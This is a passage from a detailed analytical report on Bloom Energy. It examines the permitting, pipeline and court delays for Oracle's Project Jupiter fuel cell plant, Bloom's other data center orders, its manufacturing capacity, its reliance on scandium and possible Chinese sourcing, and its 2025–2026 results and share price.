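The reason is mostly the plant's size. At the rates on Bloom's datasheet, 2.45 gigawatts running all year would emit about 32 short tons of nitrogen oxides, 140 of carbon monoxide and 107 of volatile organic compounds. These amounts are small for such a large plant and below the usual 250-ton threshold for a major federal permit. But New Mexico generally requires a state permit for anything that could emit more than 25 tons a year of a regulated pollutant.

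Opponents have also focused on carbon dioxide. In July, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026) put the campus's projected greenhouse gas emissions at 10.1 million tons a year, twice those of Albuquerque. By October the projection was 8.8 million tons, according to *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions* (Willis, 2026).

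The lower number matches Bloom's own figures. At Bloom's average lifetime efficiency, 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells running at full power emit about 8 million metric tons a year, or 8.8 million short tons. The July figure would fit a plant of about 2.8 gigawatts, or a smaller one with badly worn cells, so the developers may have changed either the plant's size or the efficiency they assumed. Oracle also plans to buy renewable energy, but Willis notes that this energy may not directly power Jupiter, in which case the local emissions would stay the same.

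Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reports a different problem with the emissions modeling. State officials noticed that some estimated pollutant concentrations had doubled in the latest version. Concentrations depend on things like exhaust height, wind and terrain as well as on how much the plant emits, so the doubling doesn't mean that the fuel cells are twice as dirty, and the estimates may still be within legal limits. But regulators have good reason to check the estimates again before the developers build the plant.

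The New Mexico Environment Department's permit text, apparently a draft, would also prohibit any source of regulated air pollutants that it does not list, including temporary and portable ones. So while the developers wait for fuel cells or gas, they could not bring in truck-mounted turbines, as xAI did in Memphis, without further approval.

#### The lawsuits

The Environment Department first planned a public hearing for October 19, then moved it up to September 14. Before the hearing, the environmental group New Energy Economy asked the New Mexico Supreme Court to stop it. The group argued that the hearing was premature because the pipeline that would feed the plant had not received its own regulatory approvals.

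This makes some sense, since a fuel cell plant is useless without gas. But large projects often need several approvals, and having to get them one after another could add years to a developer's wait.

On August 23, the court unanimously paused the hearing. In a second order, it told the state engineer to pause an emergency permit for a well that supplied water for construction, according to the office of Rep. Stansbury, a New Mexico congresswoman who had asked for an account of the project's water use. On September 1, the court refused the developers' request to restart part of the air permit proceedings, News From The States reports. *NM attorney general files support for petitions challenging Project Jupiter* (Salas, 2026) reports that by September 3 the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had joined the dispute on the challengers' side.

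On September 17, the court rejected two challenges to the project and let permitting resume, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026). Salas reported in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (2026) that this vote was also unanimous. The delay had lasted less than four weeks, but the developers said they could not spare the time.

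Jennifer Bradfute, a lawyer for Yucca, argued that her client would lose $325 million a month starting in November if the hearing came late, News From The States reports. That is nearly $1 billion a quarter for the whole campus, or about $40 million per 100 megawatts. Sridhar put the loss from delay at $1 billion per 100 megawatts, 25 times as much. Yucca would lose income as a developer, while Oracle would lose revenue from computing, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The gap is still striking, because Yucca had every reason to present a large number.

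By late October, the argument had shifted to whether the state could decide on Project Jupiter's air quality permit by November 23, when its decision was due. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called the timetable unrealistic and reported that neither the department nor the hearing officer would make an official decision about it. A few days later, the state and the developers asked to delay the hearing. Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reported that this was the first time the developers had wanted more time. The buildings they had already put up still had no power. The project apparently still had no permit in early December.

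#### The gas pipeline

Jupiter's gas is to come through the Green Chile pipeline, which Transwestern, a subsidiary of the pipeline company Energy Transfer, wants to build from an existing line. It would be 17.8 miles long and carry up to 400,000 million Btu a day, according to the *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate gas pipelines.

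The pipeline is barely large enough. At Bloom's average lifetime efficiency, 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells need about 411,000 million Btu of gas a day at full power. The same capacity of new cells needs only 370,000, and the installed capacity probably includes spares that would not all run at once. But the developers could not keep compensating for worn cells by using more gas, because the pipeline would reach its capacity.

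Transwestern first tried to build the line under its blanket certificate, which lets a pipeline company build smaller projects without separate FERC approval unless someone files a protest that isn't resolved. FERC staff protested in April 2026 because Transwestern had not supplied a finding from the state's historic preservation office that the line would leave historic properties unharmed. Transwestern missed the May deadline to supply the finding, so the project now needs its own approval.

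FERC scheduled its environmental assessment for September 4 and gave other agencies until December 3 to decide. The December deadline does not apply to FERC itself. The project was still on FERC's list of pending pipelines in September.

The federal and state governments also control land along the route. In May, the federal government approved a crossing of 16 miles of public land after an accelerated 14-day review, Grant County Beat reports. But New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, has twice refused to let the line cross state trust land. The second time, she cited "extreme" burdens on the state's natural resources.

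The state's refusal may not be final. A company with FERC approval can go to court to take the land it needs for a pipeline, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that this power extends to state-owned land. Transwestern could also look for a route around the state land, though either option could take time.

In August 2026, Energy Transfer moved the pipeline's expected start from that month to February 2027, according to KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026). Oracle responded that Jupiter "remains on schedule." A six-month delay would probably have put the project behind schedule, unless Oracle never expected to use the gas right away.

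Energy Transfer plans another line, the Red Chile Lateral, 50 feet from Green Chile. It would branch off a West Texas-to-Phoenix pipeline, more than 500 miles long, that also needs federal approval. A second connection could eventually make Jupiter's gas supply more secure, though two pipes so close together could fail in the same accident.

#### Is 2029 a reasonable date for first power?

According to Daldrup and colleagues, the research firm SemiAnalysis moved its main forecast for Jupiter's first power from 2027 to 2029 in May 2026. After interviewing state officials and an environmental group suing to stop the project, Daldrup and colleagues suggested that it could slip into the 2030s or be canceled. They write for a short seller's publisher, and the environmental group wants the project to fail, so neither is a neutral forecaster.

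The official documents confirm a delay, but not a two-year one. *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026) reported in October that construction of the microgrid had not started because the developers were waiting for the air permit. Under the pipeline's own schedule, gas cannot arrive before February 2027. If both approvals came in the first half of 2027, Bloom could probably deliver some power by the end of that year, given how quickly it has worked elsewhere. The court ruling in September removed one serious threat that SemiAnalysis could not have foreseen in May.

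FERC has not yet approved the pipeline, the dispute over state land is unresolved, and opponents could appeal an air permit. First power seems more likely in late 2027 or 2028 than in 2029, though 2029 is plausible. Full power would take longer and would also depend on how fast Bloom can make thousands of Energy Servers.

Sridhar responds to worries about delays by saying that Bloom will never be the bottleneck when a customer opens a data center. So far that has been true at Jupiter, where the fuel cells aren't delaying the campus, but Oracle can't use them to run chips until they have a permit and gas.

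### Projects with other buyers

AEP buys fuel cells itself and supplies the data center, so Brookfield does not appear to be funding its orders. The 73 megawatts for Amazon in Hilliard, Ohio, appear to account for most of AEP's initial 100-megawatt order, but it is unclear whether that plant is running.

#### AEP's $2.65 billion order and the Wyoming campus

The much larger second order covers at most 900 megawatts. Daldrup and colleagues link it to a planned campus outside Cheyenne, Wyoming, and report that the campus lost its developer, Crusoe, in June 2026. They also compared AEP's investor presentations and found that the fuel cells' deployment target had moved from no later than the end of 2028 to "no later than 2030."

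Both dates are deadlines, so AEP could still finish in 2028. But a utility has little reason to give itself two more years unless it thinks it may need them, and losing a developer would be an obvious reason it might. When Daldrup and colleagues asked AEP about their findings, the company referred them to its earlier statements.

An unnamed hyperscaler backs the order but can leave by paying the costs AEP has incurred plus roughly 10 percent. If AEP had spent $1 billion by then, the hyperscaler would owe about $1.1 billion. This protects AEP well, but it protects Bloom only for equipment that AEP has already bought or is bound to buy. The hyperscaler's commitment is therefore weakest now, before most of the spending.

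#### Up to 700 megawatts for Google

AEP has since disclosed a plan to supply Google with nearly emission-free electricity from up to 700 megawatts of Bloom fuel cells with carbon capture. Sridhar described it on the October call as the first project of its kind.

At average efficiency and full output, 700 megawatts of fuel cells produce about 2.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The operator would have to capture the carbon dioxide, compress it, and send it to underground storage. The fuel cells' concentrated exhaust makes only the capture easier, and the injection wells need their own permits. The plant also needs about 117,000 million Btu of natural gas a day, more than a quarter of the Green Chile pipeline's planned capacity.

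These may well be the same fuel cells that AEP ordered for Wyoming. Crusoe's original partner there was the pipeline company Tallgrass, which has a carbon dioxide storage project in the area, and 700 megawatts fits within the 900 that AEP had left under its agreement. If they are the same, Google would be the unnamed hyperscaler, and AEP would be paying about $3,800 per kilowatt. If the Google plan is separate, AEP's total purchases would exceed the one gigawatt it agreed to in 2024. The account of the call doesn't settle the question, so adding the two figures risks counting the same equipment twice.

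#### Nebius in New Jersey

Nebius's order is the clearest example of a recent order that became a power plant. The local planning board approved the fuel cells within three months of Bloom signing the contract, and Bloom had the first power ready two months after that. IDF, not Brookfield, appears to be the financier.

Bloom did not give the plant's size or name its gas supplier on the call. Nebius's known campus in the state, in Vineland, has a planned capacity of up to 300 megawatts. If that is the site, that figure is a reasonable ceiling for the fuel cells.

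Nebius quickly got the local planning decision it needed, while Jupiter needs a state air permit, federal approval for a pipeline and access to state land.

#### Smaller and less certain projects

Equinix has been buying Bloom's fuel cells for its data centers for years. In February 2025, the two companies reported about 75 megawatts in operation and another 30 under construction across 19 sites. These orders predate Brookfield's framework.

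On the October call, Sridhar also said that Bloom was sending its first units to Texas, but did not name the customer. He added that the US Army had conditionally awarded a long lease to Indelible, a Bloom partner, to build and run commercial power plants on Army bases. Neither the Texas shipment nor the Army lease is a firm data center order.

### How much is running

The table lists the megawatts the companies have disclosed. Equinix's figures are from February 2025, so some or all of its 30 megawatts under construction should now be running.

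| Project | Source of the money | Running or ready | Under construction | Only announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European site | Brookfield | None known | None known | Size undisclosed |
| Oracle, Utah | Probably Brookfield | Size undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Oracle, Project Jupiter | Undisclosed | 0 | 0 (buildings only) | Up to 2,450 |
| AEP, $2.65 billion order | AEP | None known | None known | Up to 900 |
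| AEP for Google | AEP | None known | None known | Up to 700, perhaps within the 900 |
| AEP for Amazon, Hilliard | AEP | Unclear | Unclear | 73 |
| Nebius, New Jersey | Apparently IDF | First power; size undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Equinix | Not Brookfield's framework | About 75 | About 30 | None known |

Disclosed capacity is about 75 megawatts running, 30 under construction and 3,400 only announced. The announced figure is 4,100 megawatts if the Google project is separate from AEP's earlier order.

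The first two numbers are certainly too low, because they leave out Utah and New Jersey. By the end of June 2026, the Brookfield ventures had bought up to $1.24 billion of equipment and installation, or 240 to 420 megawatts at the prices estimated earlier. Even if all of it were running, it would equal only 6 to 12 percent of the capacity that customers have announced but not started to build.

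## Whether Bloom can make enough fuel cells

Customers have announced plans for 3,400 to 4,100 megawatts of Bloom fuel cells beyond those they are already installing. That is about two years of output from the factories Bloom planned to have by the end of 2026. Adding factory capacity looks fairly easy and cheap, but getting enough scandium oxide, which goes into every cell, could be harder. Bloom very probably gets much of it from China, although its chief executive has repeatedly said otherwise.

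### The factories

A cell starts as a sheet of ceramic electrolyte about as thick as a human hair. Bloom buys at least some of these sheets from suppliers in Asia. In Fremont, it prints the electrodes onto them as layers of ink and hardens the layers in a furnace. It then assembles the cells into columns, which the Newark plant builds into Energy Servers. Bloom also has an assembly plant in South Korea through a joint venture with SK ecoplant.

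The main Fremont factory covers 164,000 square feet, slightly less than an average Walmart Supercenter. Bloom Energy designed the Newark plant so that the company could build exact copies of it, and has another 25 acres there for expansion or suppliers' factories.

Bloom planned to double its capacity from one gigawatt a year to two by the end of 2026, and Utility Dive's *Increasing capacity to meet demand* reported that the expansion was on track. Management told investors in October 2025 that two gigawatts would support about four times Bloom's 2025 revenue (Kindig, 2025, *Bloom Energy Q3 Doubling Capacity in FY2026 for 4x 2025 Revenue*). That works out to about $8 billion a year, or $4,000 per kilowatt, in the middle of the price range estimated earlier.

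Daldrup and colleagues report that Bloom told investors in April 2026 that its existing manufacturing sites could go beyond two gigawatts and support five gigawatts a year with more capital spending. Bloom does not appear to have published a date or budget for this.

#### What expansion costs

Bloom spent $231 million on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, mainly in Fremont and Newark, which was four times what it spent in all of 2025, according to 董. If all of that went toward the second gigawatt, the expansion cost $231 per kilowatt of yearly capacity. At a price of $3,000 per kilowatt and a gross margin of one-third, a gigawatt of fuel cells earns about $1 billion in gross profit, so the new equipment would pay for itself in about three months of full production.

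This supports Bloom's claim that expansion pays for itself within months, as reported in StatementDog's summary of the July earnings call. The estimate is rough, because Bloom probably paid for part of the second gigawatt before 2026 and spent some of the 2026 money on later growth. Even if the expansion cost twice as much, it would pay for itself in half a year. At the same rate, going from two gigawatts to five would cost about $700 million.

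The payback is quick only if the factories are busy. New production lines also run slowly and waste more material at first. Edwards, the finance chief, warned in October that start-up costs would hold down gross margins in 2027.

#### Is two gigawatts a year enough for $25 billion?

Brookfield's $25 billion would buy roughly 5 to 8.5 gigawatts of fuel cells. A factory that makes two gigawatts a year would need about 2.5 to 4.25 years to produce them, if it made nothing else.

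Bloom also has to replace worn cells at existing plants. In April, the investment bank TD Cowen estimated that this takes about 300 megawatts of new cells a year and would take about 500 within two years, Daldrup and colleagues report. If those replacements come from the same production lines, only 1.5 gigawatts a year would remain for new plants, and Brookfield's order would take 3.3 to 5.7 years to fill.

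If the original end date of August 2030 still applies, Brookfield had about four years left when it raised the limit. Two gigawatts a year might then be just enough for Brookfield but would leave little for AEP and other customers. At five gigawatts a year, Bloom could fill the whole Brookfield order in less than two years and still make its replacements.

### Why the cells need scandium

The electrolyte is mostly zirconium oxide, which changes its crystal structure as it cools and can crack. Mixing in another oxide prevents this. It also leaves some oxygen sites in the crystal empty, and oxygen ions cross the electrolyte by hopping between these sites. Yttrium oxide works and is much easier to buy than scandium oxide, but scandium ions are closer in size to the zirconium ions they replace, so they interfere less with the movement of oxygen.

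A stack with a better electrolyte needs significantly fewer cells to make the same power, according to *Demystifying Scandium Oxide*, a July 2026 article on Bloom's website by chief operating officer Satish Chitoori. Bloom has developed other materials that could do a similar job, but considers scandium oxide the best choice for its current fuel cells.

Bloom could use less scandium by putting less of it in the ceramic or by making the ceramic sheets thinner. Its patents cover mixtures in which 8 to 11 percent of the molecules are scandium oxide, and usually specify 10 percent. With too little scandium, the ceramic's ability to carry oxygen ions declines faster as it ages, so the cell wears out sooner. Thinner sheets have less electrical resistance but break more easily.

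Daldrup and colleagues argue that Bloom's own patents call for more of these additives. The passage they quote is weaker evidence than this implies, because its remedy for the aging problem combines scandium oxide with cerium oxide and either yttrium or ytterbium oxide. Using more additive in total therefore doesn't have to mean using more scandium. A new mixture would still need long testing, because Bloom guarantees the performance of its plants for years.

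### A market of about 80 tonnes a year

Scandium is more abundant in the Earth's crust than lead, but it is spread so thinly that hardly anyone mines it as a main product. Producers recover it from the waste of other industries, such as titanium and nickel processing. Daldrup and colleagues counted 79 tonnes of scandium oxide production in 2025, close to the 80 tonnes they attribute to the US Geological Survey. They put world consumption at about 60 tonnes. They also cite an estimate that China produces as much as 90 percent of the world's scandium.

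Bloom is the main customer for scandium. Project Blue called it the largest end user in the title of its coverage of Bloom's 2022 results, *Scandium’s largest end user, Bloom Energy, announces Q4 and FY22 financial results*, and Chitoori writes that Bloom believes it still is.

There is little production elsewhere. Rio Tinto makes about three tonnes a year in Quebec. Sumitomo Metal Mining recovers scandium from nickel ore in the Philippines, in a region whose yearly output has not meaningfully exceeded eight tonnes of oxide. Two larger projects are years away:

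- Sunrise Energy Metals plans to produce 60 tonnes a year in Australia, starting around 2028. The defense company Lockheed Martin has an option on the first 15 tonnes each year.
- NioCorp plans to produce about 100 tonnes a year in Nebraska. It hopes to make its first products in late 2029, but scandium may not be among them, and it is still seeking up to $800 million in federal loans.

#### How China's export licenses work

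In April 2025, China began requiring a license for each export of scandium, on national security grounds. The exporter applies to the Ministry of Commerce, which reviews the buyer and the intended use. A sales representative of Hunan Oriental Scandium, a large Chinese producer, told Hunterbrook that the final user must supply details of its finances, business and main products, even if it buys through a company in a third country. The review typically takes 45 days, and the goods also need an inspection.

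The rule lets China reduce exports without announcing a ban. Yttrium came under the same controls, and China's exports of it to the United States fell from 333 tonnes in the eight months before April 2025 to 17 tonnes in the following eight.

China also adopted a broader rule covering foreign products that contain even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended it until November 10, 2026, as part of a trade truce. Under that rule, a company in Thailand or Japan could need a Chinese license to sell Bloom a ceramic sheet made with Chinese scandium.

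### Hunterbrook's scandium model

Daldrup and colleagues estimated how much scandium oxide Bloom would need to make five gigawatts of fuel cells in 2030, about the amount some Wall Street analysts forecast. Hunterbrook's affiliated fund had a financial interest in the estimate because it had bet against Bloom and owned a stake in NioCorp, which would benefit if investors came to see scandium as scarce.

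The calculation starts with one cell. An electrolyte sheet with an area of 100 square centimeters and a thickness of 0.01 centimeters has a volume of one cubic centimeter and weighs 5.7 grams. About 11 percent of that weight is scandium oxide:

5.7 g × 0.109 ≈ 0.62 g per cell

Each cell produces 25 watts, so a gigawatt takes 40 million cells:

40,000,000 × 0.62 g ≈ 25 tonnes per gigawatt

Bloom has to buy more than this because some parts fail during manufacturing. If 65 to 85 percent of the ceramic ends up in working products, Bloom needs roughly 30 to 39 tonnes per gigawatt.

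A second estimate uses market shares. If Bloom used half of the world's 60 tonnes in 2025 and made 0.7 to 0.8 gigawatts of new and replacement cells, it needed about 37 to 43 tonnes per gigawatt. The model uses 37. Five gigawatts of new plants would then take 185 tonnes in 2030, and replacement cells would bring the total to about 220. Other buyers would want about 90 tonnes, raising total demand to about 310. Supply would be only about 240 tonnes, even though Daldrup and colleagues partly counted mines that don't exist yet.

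#### Why the tonnes per gigawatt differ

Dividing 220 tonnes by 5 gigawatts gives 44 tonnes per gigawatt. But Daldrup and colleagues also wrote that 25 gigawatts a year would take about 620 tonnes, or 24.8 tonnes per gigawatt.

The lower figure matches the scandium oxide inside finished cells, while the higher figure also includes manufacturing losses and replacements. At the model's purchasing rate of 37 tonnes per gigawatt, 25 gigawatts would take 925 tonnes before replacements, so the 620-tonne figure is favorable to Bloom.

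#### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one part of the model at a time. It assumes 0.95 gigawatts of replacement cells in 2030, the amount implied by the 35 tonnes the model adds for them.

| Assumption for 2030 | Bloom's need (tonnes) | World surplus or shortage (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Hunterbrook's expected case | 220 | Shortage of 70 |
| Other buyers' demand grows 10 percent a year from 2025 | 220 | Shortage of 30 |
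| 85 percent of the ceramic ends up in working products | 175 | Shortage of 25 |
| Bloom makes 3 gigawatts for new plants instead of 5 | 145 | Surplus of 5 |
| Sheets are a quarter thinner, with 15 percent less scandium in the mix | 140 | Surplus of 10 |
| Bloom needs 20 tonnes per gigawatt | 120 | Surplus of 30 |

The last row uses another figure from the same investigation. Hunan Oriental's general manager said in a 2025 interview that solid oxide fuel cells used about 20 tonnes of scandium oxide a year, half of what the model assumes. If Bloom used three-quarters of that, or 15 tonnes, it needed about 20 tonnes per gigawatt. Finished cells should contain 25 tonnes per gigawatt, so the manager's estimate may be too low or describe an earlier year. The gap between his figure and the model's shows how uncertain outside estimates of this market are.

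In the model, other buyers' demand roughly triples in five years, from about 30 tonnes to 90, regardless of price. In a real shortage, the price would rise and some of those buyers would switch to other materials.

Bloom could afford to outbid most other scandium buyers. At an illustrative $1,000 per kilogram, 37 tonnes of scandium oxide would cost $37 million, or $37 per kilowatt, a little over 1 percent of what Bloom charges for the equipment. Bloom may have paid more than that in the past, since Thunder Said Energy, a research consultancy, cites scandium as a reason the cells are expensive to make. But even at $5,000 per kilogram, the scandium would cost $185 per kilowatt, or about 6 percent of a price of $3,000 per kilowatt. A high price would also attract new producers, although a mine financed in 2028 won't add much supply by 2030.

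The model therefore gives good reason to think that five gigawatts a year would strain the market, but it is poor evidence that this output is physically impossible. It also doesn't imply a shortage in 2026. In October, Bloom forecast revenue of $4.4 billion to $4.6 billion for the year. That corresponds to at most about 1.7 gigawatts of new equipment at the prices Daldrup and colleagues use. Including replacements, Bloom would need about 75 tonnes, which is less than the 83 tonnes the model leaves for it after other buyers take their share.

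#### Supply from outside China

The model's argument that Bloom needs Chinese scandium is much stronger. In the model, world production is 118 tonnes in 2026, about 86 percent of it Chinese. The roughly 17 tonnes produced elsewhere would be enough for less than half a gigawatt of fuel cells if each gigawatt needs 37 tonnes. Even at 20 tonnes per gigawatt, it would be enough for only 0.85 gigawatts, less than Bloom is likely to make this year.

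To do without China, Bloom would need a large stockpile or a source that Hunterbrook missed. Daldrup and colleagues doubt that Bloom has such a stockpile because its inventory of raw materials, $400.2 million at the end of March, has grown more slowly than its sales. But a year's supply of 50 tonnes would cost only $50 million at $1,000 per kilogram, so it could easily be part of that inventory. The inventory is much less likely to include several years' supply at the planned rate of growth.

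In the model, about 60 tonnes a year of supply from outside China will be unclaimed by other buyers by 2030. The full $25 billion of Brookfield purchases would take 185 to 315 tonnes, or 46 to 79 tonnes a year over four years. Brookfield's projects alone could therefore use all of the available non-Chinese supply, and they would need much of it before the new mines open.

### Does Bloom's scandium come from China?

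Sridhar has denied it in broad terms. On the April 2025 earnings call, he said "there is no China supply chain for us." In June 2026, he said at a Wall Street Journal event that China "was a country we avoided."

Daldrup and colleagues examined trade records that list at least four shipments of scandium oxide from Hunan Oriental to Bloom's Delaware plant between August 2023 and May 2024. These shipments are hard to reconcile with a policy of avoiding China since the company's early years. They came before the export controls, though, so they don't establish where Bloom buys now.

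There is also more recent evidence, of varying quality.

A Thai subsidiary of the Chinese ceramics maker Three Circle shipped Bloom more than 154 tonnes of electrolyte sheets between July 2024 and November 2025. At 5.7 grams per sheet, that is about 27 million sheets, enough for 675 megawatts of fuel cells. Bloom probably made a little over one gigawatt of new and replacement cells in that period, so the subsidiary may have supplied up to about 60 percent of Bloom's electrolyte. The true share is lower if the recorded weight includes packaging or if many of the sheets broke. Three Circle buys its main raw materials in China, according to its draft prospectus for a Hong Kong share listing.

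The South Korean company Amosense makes ceramic sheets for Bloom from materials supplied by KV Materials, which belongs to the Chinese group Vital. KV Materials bought about $83 million of goods from Vital's Hong Kong subsidiary in 2025, though the accounts don't show how much of that was scandium.

Bloom has received almost 300 drums of scandium-bearing material from the Japanese company DKK since September 2024. Daldrup and colleagues suspect the scandium came from China because DKK has a trading subsidiary in Shanghai. The evidence for a Chinese origin is weaker here than for the other two routes, because the scandium could have come from the Philippines. Sumitomo refines Philippine scandium in Japan and has had a long-term contract with an unnamed American fuel cell maker.

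The Hunan Oriental representative also told a Hunterbrook reporter that the company was Bloom's largest supplier of scandium, and that its material reached American customers but was "not exported directly." These claims would mean little alone, because a salesperson has reason to boast to a possible buyer. But a photograph from Bloom's May 2026 supplier conference shows the logos of Hunan Oriental, Three Circle and Vital, and Vital apparently received a supplier award from Bloom.

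This is good evidence that Chinese scandium was still reaching Bloom in late 2025, and probably in 2026. The Thai shipments are the most persuasive evidence because they are large and Three Circle described its raw materials in a document for its investors.

#### Bloom's answer

Bloom did not reply to Hunterbrook's questions before the investigation appeared. Chitoori's article had come out the day before. In the July 9 filing that disputed the accounting claims, Bloom also rejected the conclusions about scandium and said its supply "is not dependent on China," either now or for future growth. It said it had enough scandium oxide for current demand and its backlog, and saw a way to supply 25 gigawatts of production a year.

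"Not dependent on China" is weaker than Sridhar's claim that Bloom has no Chinese suppliers. A company can buy from China without depending on it if it can quickly get the same material elsewhere. Neither Chitoori's article nor the filing repeats Sridhar's claim. Chitoori writes only that no single supplier or country determines Bloom's destiny.

Bloom also made more careful claims in its earlier filings than its chief executive did. Its annual report describes a supply chain without "significant exposure to China." According to Daldrup and colleagues, Bloom reported in a quarterly filing in late 2025 that 70 percent of the rare earth metals in certain electronic parts from its indirect suppliers came from China. The figure doesn't cover the electrolyte, but it conflicts with the chief executive's claim that Bloom has no Chinese supply chain at all.

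### Is 25 gigawatts a year believable?

Bloom's claim to have enough scandium for its backlog is plausible. The equipment part of the backlog was worth about $6 billion in spring 2026. That would buy roughly two gigawatts of fuel cells, which would require about 75 tonnes of scandium oxide.

Making 25 gigawatts of fuel cells a year would take more than 12 times Bloom's planned capacity for 2026 and, by Hunterbrook's lower estimate, nearly eight times the scandium oxide the world produced in 2025. Chitoori argues that industry already handles the raw material. Companies process about 10 million tonnes of titanium ore a year, more than half of it outside China, and their waste could yield several hundred tonnes of scandium oxide. Nickel, cobalt and uranium processing could yield more.

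This is a reasonable estimate of what might be possible, but someone has to build the recovery plants. Rio Tinto's three tonnes a year in Quebec come from this kind of titanium waste. Bloom says it has developed its own recovery processes, which might work better, but it has not identified a plant that uses them or said how much they produce. It once treated old mine waste in Montana to concentrate the scandium, but ended the lease in 2016.

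Bloom could settle most of the dispute by publishing how much scandium oxide a cell contains and how much it buys from each country, but it has published neither. Bloomberg News (2026) also reported, in *Bloom Energy criticism spotlights obscure but vital rare mineral*, that the company had not disclosed where its scandium comes from. Bloom says secrecy protects its supply chain, which is a fair commercial reason when one buyer accounts for about half of a very small market. It could still publish the Chinese share without naming any supplier.

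On December 4, 2026, a shareholder sued Bloom and 13 current and former officers and directors over their statements about Chinese scandium (Romero, 2026, *Shareholder sues Bloom Energy over alleged hidden China scandium pipeline*). If the case reaches the stage where the two sides exchange evidence, Bloom may have to produce its purchasing records.

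## Bloom's results and share price since the agreement

Bloom's shares rose 26.5 percent to close at $109.91 on October 13, 2025, the day of the Brookfield announcement. In late November 2026 they traded at about $170, less than half their peak. Revenue more than doubled over the same period, and Bloom became solidly profitable. But its cash receipts lag well behind its sales, and it has not updated its backlog figure since February.

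### The jump of October 13, 2025

Reports of that day's gain differ because they used prices from different hours. *Bloom Energy stock soars after $5 billion AI infrastructure deal with Brookfield* (Investing.com, 2025) gave an early figure of 20 percent. *Bloom Energy Stock Shines on AI Data Center Partnership* (Martin, 2025) put the gain at 30.2 percent shortly before noon. The closing figure comes from *Bloom Energy (BE) Soars to New High on $5-Billion Backing from Brookfield* (Ballesteros, 2025), which also gives the day's high as $115.20.

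The closing price implies that the shares had ended the previous trading day at about $86.87. Bloom Energy (2025) reported 236.4 million shares outstanding at the end of September, so the rise of about $23 a share added roughly $5.4 billion to the company's market value. That is more than the $5 billion maximum Brookfield agreed to spend. At a gross margin of 30 percent, Bloom would earn $1.5 billion on $5 billion of sales, before research, selling costs and tax. Spread evenly over five years and discounted at 10 percent, that gross profit would have been worth about $1.1 billion in October 2025.

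Service fees don't make up the difference. One gigawatt of fuel cells would bring in about $175 million a year, or $3.5 billion over 20 years, at the 2 cents per kilowatt-hour assumed earlier for maintenance. Bloom's gross margin on service was 10 percent in 2025, which would leave about $350 million in gross profit over the 20 years.

Investors were therefore probably pricing in sales well beyond the first $5 billion. Earning $5.4 billion in gross profit at a 30 percent margin takes about $18 billion of extra sales, and more if future profits are discounted. Sales could grow if Brookfield's money also financed plants for other customers, or if a large investor's approval reassured lenders and data center operators who had never used the technology.

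Some of the rise had little to do with Brookfield. The S&P 500 gained about 1.6 percent that day as it recovered from a sharp fall the previous Friday. Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back for less, may also have pushed the price up by closing their positions. Martin reports that they had recently reduced their bets by 8.3 percent. Investors were also already enthusiastic about Bloom, whose market value, according to Blum, went from $2.5 billion to about $28 billion in the year to mid-October.

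Professional analysts were much more cautious. Their average 12-month price target was $59.99, according to Martin, and 11 of the 21 firms covering the company rated the shares "hold" or worse.

Investors' bet on further sales looked better after Brookfield raised its limit to $25 billion. If Brookfield spent it all, Bloom would earn about $7.5 billion at the same margin. But investors' confidence wavered, as the shares had lost their whole October gain by the end of 2025, when they traded at roughly $87.

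### Revenue and profit

The gross margin and operating profit in the table are Bloom's adjusted figures, which mainly exclude the cost of paying employees in shares. Net profit and cash flow follow standard accounting rules.

| Period | Revenue ($ million) | Adjusted gross margin | Adjusted operating profit ($ million) | Net profit ($ million) | Operating cash flow ($ million) | Forecast for 2026 revenue, issued with the results |
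|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2,024.0 | 30.3% | 221.0 | −88.4 | 113.9 | $3.1–3.3 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | 751.1 | 31.5% | 129.7 | 70.7 | 73.6 | First increase |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1,065.4 | 34.3% | 239.6 | 196.3 | 226.4 | $3.9–4.2 billion (second increase) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1,235.8 | 35% | 286 | 250.3 | −27.1 | $4.4–4.6 billion (third increase) |

Bloom's 2025 loss included $98.6 million of one-time costs from retiring and converting debt. Without them, the company would have made a small profit (Bloom Energy, 2026).

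The improvement in 2026 came mostly from volume. Third-quarter revenue was 138 percent higher than a year earlier, while adjusted operating expenses rose only 26 percent, according to 董. Edwards pointed out that the quarter's adjusted operating profit exceeded the total for 2025. dpa-AFX's *Bloom Energy Swings To Profit In Q3* (2026) reports a net profit of $250.3 million for the quarter, compared with a loss of $23.1 million a year earlier.

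Low taxes also lifted Bloom's profit. The company set aside only $1.5 million for income tax on $200.3 million of pretax profit in the second quarter, presumably because it can offset profits with part of the $3.7 billion in losses accumulated since its founding (Bloom Energy, 2026). At the federal rate of 21 percent, the tax would have been about $42 million. Long-term projections based on current after-tax profit could therefore be too high if they don't allow for a higher tax rate.

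Bloom started 2026 expecting revenue of about $3.2 billion for the year and by October expected about $4.5 billion. Its revenue for the first nine months was $3.05 billion, so it needs another $1.35 billion to $1.55 billion in the fourth quarter. Management said where it finishes in that range would depend on a small number of deliveries near the end of December. If a site is ready in January instead of December, the 2026 total would look disappointing even if the customer takes everything it ordered.

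Bloom raised its October revenue forecast but still expects an adjusted gross margin of about 34 percent for the year. *Bloom Energy Earnings* (Aguilar, 2026) attributes this to the costs of expanding production. Profit per dollar of sales has therefore probably stopped rising for now.

### Why cash fell while profit rose

Bloom reported its highest profit of the year in the third quarter, but its operations used $27.1 million of cash. This was mainly because some contracts let Bloom bill part of a sale only after it has recorded the revenue, for instance when a site reaches a construction milestone.

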